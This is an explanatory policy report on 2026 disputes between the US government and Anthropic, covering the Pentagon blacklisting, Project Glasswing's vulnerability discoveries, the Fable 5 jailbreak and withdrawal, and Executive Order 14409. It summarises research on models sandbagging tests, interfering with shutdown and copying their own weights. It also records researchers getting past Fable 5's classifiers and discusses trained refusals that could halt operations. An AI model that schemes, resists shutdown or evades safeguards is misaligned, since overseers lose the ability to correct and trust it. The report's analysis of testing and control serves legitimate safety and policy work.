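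Under the majority's very broad reading, every major developer "manipulates" its product, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. Their remaining protection is that an agency head must find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. Judges tend to defer to such findings on national security, especially in wartime. A developer that wants to keep its government business therefore has reason to treat the ruling as a warning about other refusals as well as those involving autonomous weapons.

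The different wording of the two laws explains why one designation could fall and the other stand, but it explains the disagreement about free speech less well. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Yet government lawyers had told Lin they feared secret changes to Claude "regardless" of the Pentagon's contractual rights, so signing the contract would not have removed their concern. Perhaps the best defence of Katsas's view is that a refusal to sign could still be a reason to trust a supplier less. Lin was also judging broader and more hostile measures, including the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

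For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may use Claude. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic's lawyers argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta also urged a rehearing.

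The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, before the court had announced a decision, Samuel Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the judges makes a rehearing more likely than usual.

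### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws of war and surveillance and pays for the forces, and courts can punish officials who break the law. Amodei was not elected, and if each supplier could add its own rules, the limits on American forces would depend on which company had won a contract and could change when that company replaced its chief executive.

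The argument also has a practical side, because a commander has to know beforehand what a tool will do. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may not supply a critical system and keep control over lawful uses of it.

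The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. In February its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The best reason for the Pentagon to refuse the two limits, even if it never meant to cross them, is that somebody would have had to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or an "autonomous" weapon. A missile-defence system that fires faster than a person can react might count as an autonomous weapon, and a dispute with the supplier about it could arise at the worst moment.

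Anthropic's argument begins with a company's freedom to decide what to sell. A company that may decline a contract may also offer a narrower one, and the customer can accept it or buy from another supplier. Suppliers of dangerous equipment routinely state the conditions under which it is safe to use. A developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and would be irresponsible to sell the model for a task in which it expects the model to kill the wrong people.

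Legality is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers often decide in secret what is lawful, and a court may not review their decision for years, if ever. Laws written for human analysts also rest on the assumption that watching everyone is too expensive to attempt. Amodei maintained that Anthropic's limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The proposal that officials call the company in real time for an exception is hard to reconcile with that distinction. If Michael described the proposal accurately, the Pentagon had good reason to reject it.

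Much of the practical disagreement comes from confusing limits written into a contract with refusals trained into the model. A trained refusal can stop the model from working during a battle, whatever the contract allows, but a contract clause can't, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the clause. The Pentagon's fear of sudden failure is therefore a reason to test for trained refusals and require the supplier to disclose them. It doesn't justify removing the two clauses, for which the Pentagon has to rely on its argument about who decides.

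Neither argument by itself justifies the designation. If elected officials must control military use, the Pentagon should refuse Anthropic's terms and buy another model, as Amodei had offered to help it do. Anthropic may refuse the contract if suppliers can decline work on grounds of conscience, but it can't insist that the Pentagon buy on its terms. The government went further when it tried to cut the company off from unrelated customers. That would discourage other suppliers from raising safety objections, including ones the Pentagon would want to hear.

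The Pentagon's case would be stronger if no other supplier could do the work. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, which suggested that the Pentagon could simply switch suppliers. Yet the government kept seeking Anthropic's help after calling it a threat. In April, the NSA and NASA were reportedly beginning to deploy Claude Mythos, about two months before a separate dispute over the model led to its withdrawal.

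### The terms other developers accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently, largely by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. It also said its technical safeguards would remain in place. In an internal memorandum that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". His judgement needs some discounting because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's place.

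OpenAI and Anthropic had similar stated aims but differed on who decides what the limits are. A limit defined by existing law adds little where the law already permits the use, which was Amodei's complaint about surveillance. The advantage for the Pentagon is that its lawyers already interpret those laws and need not ask a company what they mean. OpenAI's technical safeguards may restrict users more in practice than Anthropic's contract did, because a model or filter can block a request. These safeguards could also count as manipulation on Katsas's reading.

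Hegseth's order of 9 January makes an "any lawful use" clause standard in every later AI contract, including those for classified networks. He told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but some of their employees shared them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing how the technology could go wrong.

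### Contracts and testing

The argument over limits assumes that the Pentagon knows what its models will do, which Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticised Britain's partnership with its defence laboratory, doubted as soon as the 2025 contracts were announced. She told DefenseScoop that test and evaluation, the military's process for checking whether a system works and is safe enough to field, usually takes far longer than the time the Pentagon had spent on the four awards. The Pentagon had also recently halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. Khlaaf judged from published results that the four companies' models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems.

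Khlaaf noted that xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Adolf Hitler shortly before the awards, after the company changed Grok's standing instructions. She took this as an example of how easily a developer can shift the views a model expresses, on purpose or not. She repeated her warning that attackers could extract secret training data, and added that an enemy could plant false material in the public text that developers train on. She also worried that when models are used for office work, a small error in a summary could pass from one document to the next until it reaches an intelligence assessment.

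A Pentagon official replied in general terms that it would assess the "opportunities and risks" of the models during prototyping and was applying "risk management practices" throughout. Shanahan, who had talked openly about testing when he ran the military's AI centre, thought the official had missed an opportunity to say simply that the Pentagon would test the models in partnership with the companies. The official's answer is still partly reasonable, because the contracts paid for prototypes, and the military can reasonably buy a small amount of something to test it. Whether that is safe depends on how soon people begin to rely on the prototype, and Shanahan was sure that Pentagon staff were already using such models without permission.

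Lin's findings are more reassuring than the official was. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and cloud providers test its security. They also give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, so they are independent in the way Khlaaf asked for. However, the results are not public, and nothing shows that the tests meet the standard for a weapon.

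The government's lawyers then cast doubt on such testing, telling Lin in July 2026 that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them adequately, according to Fortune (2026). They argued that the Pentagon had to trust its supplier and could not trust Anthropic. But if its tests can't find a hidden restriction in Claude, the Pentagon can't rely on them to find one in a model from OpenAI or xAI either. Taken at face value, this argument supports Khlaaf more than it supports the designation, since the Pentagon later put several equally opaque models on its classified networks.

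Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had proposed a way to narrow this gap in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025). The paper concerns scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding its aims or abilities. In experiments, models have deliberately done badly on tests, interfered with attempts to shut them down and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights. A scheming model in an intelligence agency might misstate facts to an analyst or leak secrets.

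The Pentagon's existing principles require AI systems to be reliable, meaning that they do what their makers and users intend, and governable, meaning that people can switch them off. Apollo proposes testing reliability by giving models opportunities to scheme. Because a model might pass by hiding its behaviour, Apollo also wants control evaluations, in which testers assume the model is hostile and measure whether the surrounding safeguards would still contain it. Testers would begin in closed settings, then repeat the tests in realistic ones, first with unclassified information and low stakes. If the model misbehaved, they would return it to the closed setting.

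Two of the proposals directly address the speed of buying. Agencies would write down acceptable results before testing, so that nobody could lower the standard after seeing a poor score. They would also put maximum failure rates into prototype contracts as conditions of success. The second idea seems especially useful, because a buyer has most influence over a developer before paying. Apollo sells this kind of testing and would benefit if the Pentagon required it, but that is a weak argument against the tests.

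Control evaluations would also help address the government's stated fear about Anthropic. Whether a developer secretly trained a restriction into a model or the model acquired a goal by accident, testers have to find behaviour that may appear only under rare conditions. A second model from another company or a person trained to take over can keep an operation going when a model refuses or fails, whatever the cause.

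### The developers' own institutions

Developers have also tried to build their own links to the national security world. In August 2025, a month after the Pentagon award, Anthropic formed an advisory council of former senators and former senior officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy. Its members know how agencies buy and use technology and can tell the company how officials are likely to react. But they serve at the company's invitation and have no authority over it or the government. The council plays no part in Lin's account of the negotiations, which broke down six months after Anthropic formed the council.

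In August 2026, OpenAI launched an initiative to support oversight bodies. These bodies need technical help because an official checking how an agency uses a model may have less experience with it than the agency's staff. But an overseer that relied on OpenAI's money or tools would find it harder to criticise a contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon, and outsiders would have reason to doubt a favourable report.

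## Claude Mythos: restricted release and forced withdrawal

By April 2026, Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. While fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of Claude, the company gave the new model to selected defenders instead of selling it to the public. In June it released a successor for general use, with new safeguards. Three days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw the successor.

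### Who got the model

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven launch partners. Most were large technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The partners also included the bank JPMorganChase, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access too.

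Participants could search for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, and could stage practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Partners would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

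On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included operators and suppliers in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme that has three levels of access and is open to applications from security professionals.

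### What they found and what got fixed

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model found another very old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The developers of both projects have since fixed the flaws.

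Anthropic reported in a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Most of these totals come from Anthropic and its partners, who are holding back the details until users have installed the fixes. But UK AISI's 32-step attack test is independent evidence that the model was unusually capable.

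Anthropic gave fuller figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Open-source scan, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
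| Of those, patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, but nearly a third of the real ones were less serious than the model had rated them. If the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, the scan found about 3,900 serious flaws (6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752).

Reporting the flaws takes much longer than finding them. Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists, then writes a detailed report for the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, and Anthropic sent them 1,129, of which the model rated 175 as serious. The 530 in the table include these 175.

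Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of every severity, or about 6%. They had fixed 75 of the serious ones, or 14%. Even if all 75 patches dated from the six weeks after the launch, fixing 3,900 flaws at that pace would take more than six years. The pace should rise, since many of the reports were recent and Anthropic says it probably missed some patches. Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but most reports are still open, so that average may leave out the slowest cases.

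### When a head start helps

An attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as a model finds it, but a defender needs time to fix it, so releasing the model to both at once favors the attacker. Giving defenders early access is meant to reverse this advantage by giving them time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Withholding the model from everyone would waste that time, because other developers would soon build something similar.

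The head start protects a particular system only if

v + r + p + i < L,

where *v* is the time needed to verify a flaw, *r* to report it, *p* to write the patch and *i* to install it, and *L* is the time until attackers get a comparable model. Mythos Preview greatly shortened the search for flaws, which comes before any of these steps, and Anthropic says people have become the bottleneck. The model can also help to write patches, and many partners use it for that.

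Nobody knew how long *L* would be. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly already had similar hacking skills. They put China seven to eight months behind the American frontier. They thought restricting access helps defenders only if government and industry also share information fast enough for people to patch in time.

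Installing patches may be the weakest step. A published patch shows attackers where the old flaw was, and CAISI's ExploitBench tests found that models can sometimes turn a patch into a working attack. Glasswing could therefore make things worse for an organisation that takes months to install updates, since attackers would learn of flaws that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Each new participant also gives a thief or a careless employee another way to reach the model. These risks are reasons to admit participants carefully and spend more on repairs, not to leave the flaws for attackers to find.

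### Large firms first

Andy Ogles, chairman of the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, said at a hearing on AI security that the model had gone to "roughly 50 large companies" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026). This leaves out the nonprofits but fairly describes the best-known partners. These companies already had large security teams, and Anthropic, a private company, decided to protect them first by giving them a better tool, partly at its own expense. Several of them sell security products, so early access could also help them against competitors.

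The usual argument for starting with the makers of widely used software is that a flaw fixed in Windows or Linux is fixed for every hospital and town hall that uses it. This is a good reason, but those fixes help much less when a water company has old control equipment or a hospital's staff have set up its network badly. These organisations may have no one who can check a list of suspected flaws or shut down a system long enough to repair it.

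In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro proposed extending this kind of help to energy, water, transport and healthcare. They asked Congress for a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for using frontier models to find and fix flaws. They thought such tools would be especially valuable to state and local governments, which often lack the resources to defend themselves. The proposal would help most if the money also paid for people to make the repairs. If recipients had to supply the matching funds, the poorest might not be able to take part.

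Rosen and Covino wanted the Department of Energy's laboratories to work with developers and infrastructure operators on AI tools for industrial control systems. Ogles said his subcommittee would watch how CISA turned early access to models into practical guidance for operators. Such guidance may be the most realistic way to reach small organisations, because a town's water department can follow clear instructions more easily than it can run Mythos. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best tools. Executive Order 14409 provides for early access by "trusted partners", but the list of partners is unlikely to grow that long.

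### The withdrawal of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic responded by launching Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that blocked requests to find or exploit software flaws. Anthropic has since said that it, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Even so, the launch is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had written only a week earlier, when it expanded Glasswing, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release.

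On the evening of 11 June, Amazon gave officials a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, sells it computing power and was a Glasswing partner. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

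The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Canada's government was among those that lost access.

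Lutnick cited an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had to take the letter seriously because the department threatened it with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

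### How serious was the failure?

The Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Nobody disputes these facts, but the two sides disagree about what they meant.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so that a small failure is unlikely to let anything dangerous through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the reported technique unlocked only routine defensive work within this safety margin. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous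 abilities at once. Anthropic argued that if such a minor failure justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new model, because none can stop every jailbreak.

Some outside experts agreed. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. She said that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents and that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

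The administration's account came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to the president. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks claimed that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official blamed Anthropic's response. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* also mentioned a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. If officials could confirm that, it would be a much better reason for export controls than the jailbreak.

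Anthropic has the better public evidence on the technical question. It named the models it had compared and described the results, whereas the government has published neither the Amazon report nor its own analysis. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in keeping Fable 5 on sale, and officials had only the company's own account of the comparison that evening. Its officials had also described the jailbreak as simple, which is reassuring if other models can do the same work but worrying otherwise.

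The order didn't fit the problem well. A way around Fable 5's strong safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which already lacked those safeguards and went only to vetted defenders. The restriction on foreign nationals makes sense against spies but much less against ordinary criminals, because an American hacker could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

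### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

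The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's weights fits this rule fairly well. An ordinary foreign user fits it less well, because they only send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back.

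Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not a "release". The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from them to something like their source code.

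Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models rather than particular answers. Rozenshtein also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Overall, the order's legal basis was plausible for staff who handled the weights but weak for customers. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

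### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and that Fable 5 stayed restricted. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners.

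Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view of the old safeguards correctly, the shutdown is harder to justify.

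The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, mentioned an agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. Another developer couldn't tell from these terms how to avoid a similar order.

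Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. With such a scale, the two sides in June would have known which facts to check, but it would not have settled their argument, because they disagreed about the facts.

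### Speed and rules

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks both sides made up the rules during the crisis. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she compares it to a "pickup game", played without standard procedures or an agreed set of facts. She wants a permanent centre where companies and agencies can share classified threat information.

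Much of the record supports her. The president had chosen a voluntary process for reviewing models only ten days before the order, and the agencies had not yet set it up. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the administration had bypassed its own framework and made nobody safer. Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restrictions. With an established procedure, most of these questions would already have had answers.

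Quick action has a serious case too. Fable 5 was already on sale to a very large public, and a formal rulemaking takes months. Officials could reverse a mistaken shutdown, but they couldn't undo an attack on a power grid. Suppose *p* is the chance that a reported jailbreak is dangerous, *H* the harm it could do while experts check it, and *C* the cost of a pause. A pause makes sense if

p · H > C.

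Even a small *p* can be enough when *H* is very large. The blogger thezvi criticised the order but allowed, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, that the threat and the emergency might have been real. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that a referee must be separate from the players. Developers shouldn't decide alone whether their own products are safe enough.

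This reasoning supports a pause of a few days much better than one of nearly three weeks. Testers can quickly run the same prompts on other models, and if those models do equally well, *p* falls sharply. *C* rises the longer the pause lasts, because defenders lose a tool they use to find flaws while attackers can turn to other models. Officials could have asked CAISI to compare the models over the weekend and allowed vetted defenders to keep using Mythos 5 in the meantime.

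Hersman's "both sides" is a little generous to the government. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times, and a source close to the company said they had not objected. Anthropic may have been overconfident on 12 June, but only the government could turn its own improvised decision into a legal order. The administration soon intervened again, this time with a request rather than an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers before a wider release, according to Fortune (2026).

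Congress could write rules in advance that still let officials suspend a model at once, provided that they give the developer the evidence, have independent experts test it within days, and restore access unless the tests confirm the danger. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for public criteria from the Commerce Department, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the process. Days before the order, Amodei himself had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous release, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

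## Executive Order 14409 and the classified review of models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump took a gentler approach by issuing Executive Order 14409. The order invites developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. Under the order, the NSA decides how good at hacking a model must be to qualify for review. The agencies finished the detailed rules, known as the framework, by August, but the White House did not publish them. Several critics argue that the government now runs a de facto licensing system.

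### From 90 days to 30

Trump had intended to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, reportedly favoured the order, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just asked for mandatory testing.

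Trump signed a milder version twelve days later. The draft had given the government 90 days with a model before release, and the final text gives it 30, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The cut makes a big difference to the reviewers' workload. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that developers recently released six models within three months. If λ is the number of models that arrive per day and *W* is the number of days each spends in review, the average number under review at once is

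N = λ · W.

At a rate of six models every 90 days, a 30-day review leaves the agencies with two models to examine at any time, while a 90-day review would leave them with six. Thirty days is plenty for automated hacking tests, which take hours or days, but it may be too short to find subtler problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an inadequate review period among the order's possible weaknesses. It also notes that the order provided no new money, so the agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets.

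### What the order provides

Section 3, which contains the order's central provisions, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary procedure for developers. A model that exceeds a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term in any other way, and the threshold is secret.

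The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model meets it. It assigns "such a determination" to the director just after mentioning the threshold, but a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model qualifies. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the order as giving the director the final decision on models too, which is probably right because the threshold is secret and the NSA is the obvious agency to apply it.

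Ropes & Gray also thought it significant that this job went to an intelligence agency rather than to NIST, a civilian body that sets standards in public. The NSA has the right expertise because its staff break into foreign networks. That work also gives it a conflict of interest, because a model with exceptional hacking skills is both a danger to American networks and a tool the agency would like to have. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the review, but leaves the agencies and developers to work them out.

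The voluntary procedure lets a developer find out whether its model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. They get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from publication, as Breaking Defense (2026) described. The partners' period of early access therefore adds to the public's wait.

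Section 2 of the order allows wider access than the phrase "trusted partners" suggests. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A separate clearinghouse led by the Treasury is supposed to coordinate fixing software flaws.

The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The government can still examine such a model under CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers, which extend to biological and chemical weapons, but a different agency is in charge of that process.

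### A model goes through the review

The table shows the timeline for Heron, a hypothetical model that a developer has finished training, from the first enquiry to public release. The order sets only one of the intervals, the 30-day limit on the government's access. The last two weeks of the timeline roughly match the time OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent with selected customers in the summer of 2026, and the other intervals are invented.

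| Day | What happens | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer asks whether Heron is covered | Whether a developer asks at all |
| 1–10 | NSA staff run the classified benchmark | How long they take, and which safeguards are off |
| 10 | The NSA's director finds that Heron exceeds the threshold | How much the developer learns about the reasons |
| 14 | Both sides agree on confidentiality, and government access begins | The terms of the agreement |
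| 14–44 | Agencies test Heron and help choose trusted partners | The criteria for choosing them |
| 44 | Trusted partners receive Heron | What happens if the agencies want more time |
| 44–58 | Partners use Heron to find and fix flaws in their own systems | How long this stage lasts |
| 58 | The developer releases Heron to the public | Whether officials may object |

The developer need not lose 58 days of sales. Developers test their own models for weeks before a launch, and the government can test alongside them, so a well-planned review might delay Heron only by the two weeks the partners need. But the average time Anthropic reported for patching a serious flaw is about two weeks, so Heron would reach attackers before the slower organisations had finished patching.

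If Heron scored below the threshold on day 10, the process would end. The order does not provide for a second test, even if the developer then gave Heron further training that made it much better at hacking.

Suppose that on day 40 the testers find that Heron can take over a hospital's network. The order lets them tell the developer and ask it to wait, but gives them no power to stop the release. To force the developer to wait, the government would have to use another law, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

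### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House briefed companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. This is odd given that the order told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". The same report said the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, which may explain why officials saw little need to consult the companies.

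Only the companies that take part may read the framework. AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Meta was not one of the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. But joining the process is weak evidence that a company has handed over a model. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say when companies would begin to use the framework or who had seen it.

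In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to UK AISI, which depends on early access to American models.

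Outsiders also know little about the trusted partners. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access in early August and found no published criteria for joining them. She thinks the list may be the most consequential part of the process, because it determines which companies can use the best available model to defend themselves and compete.

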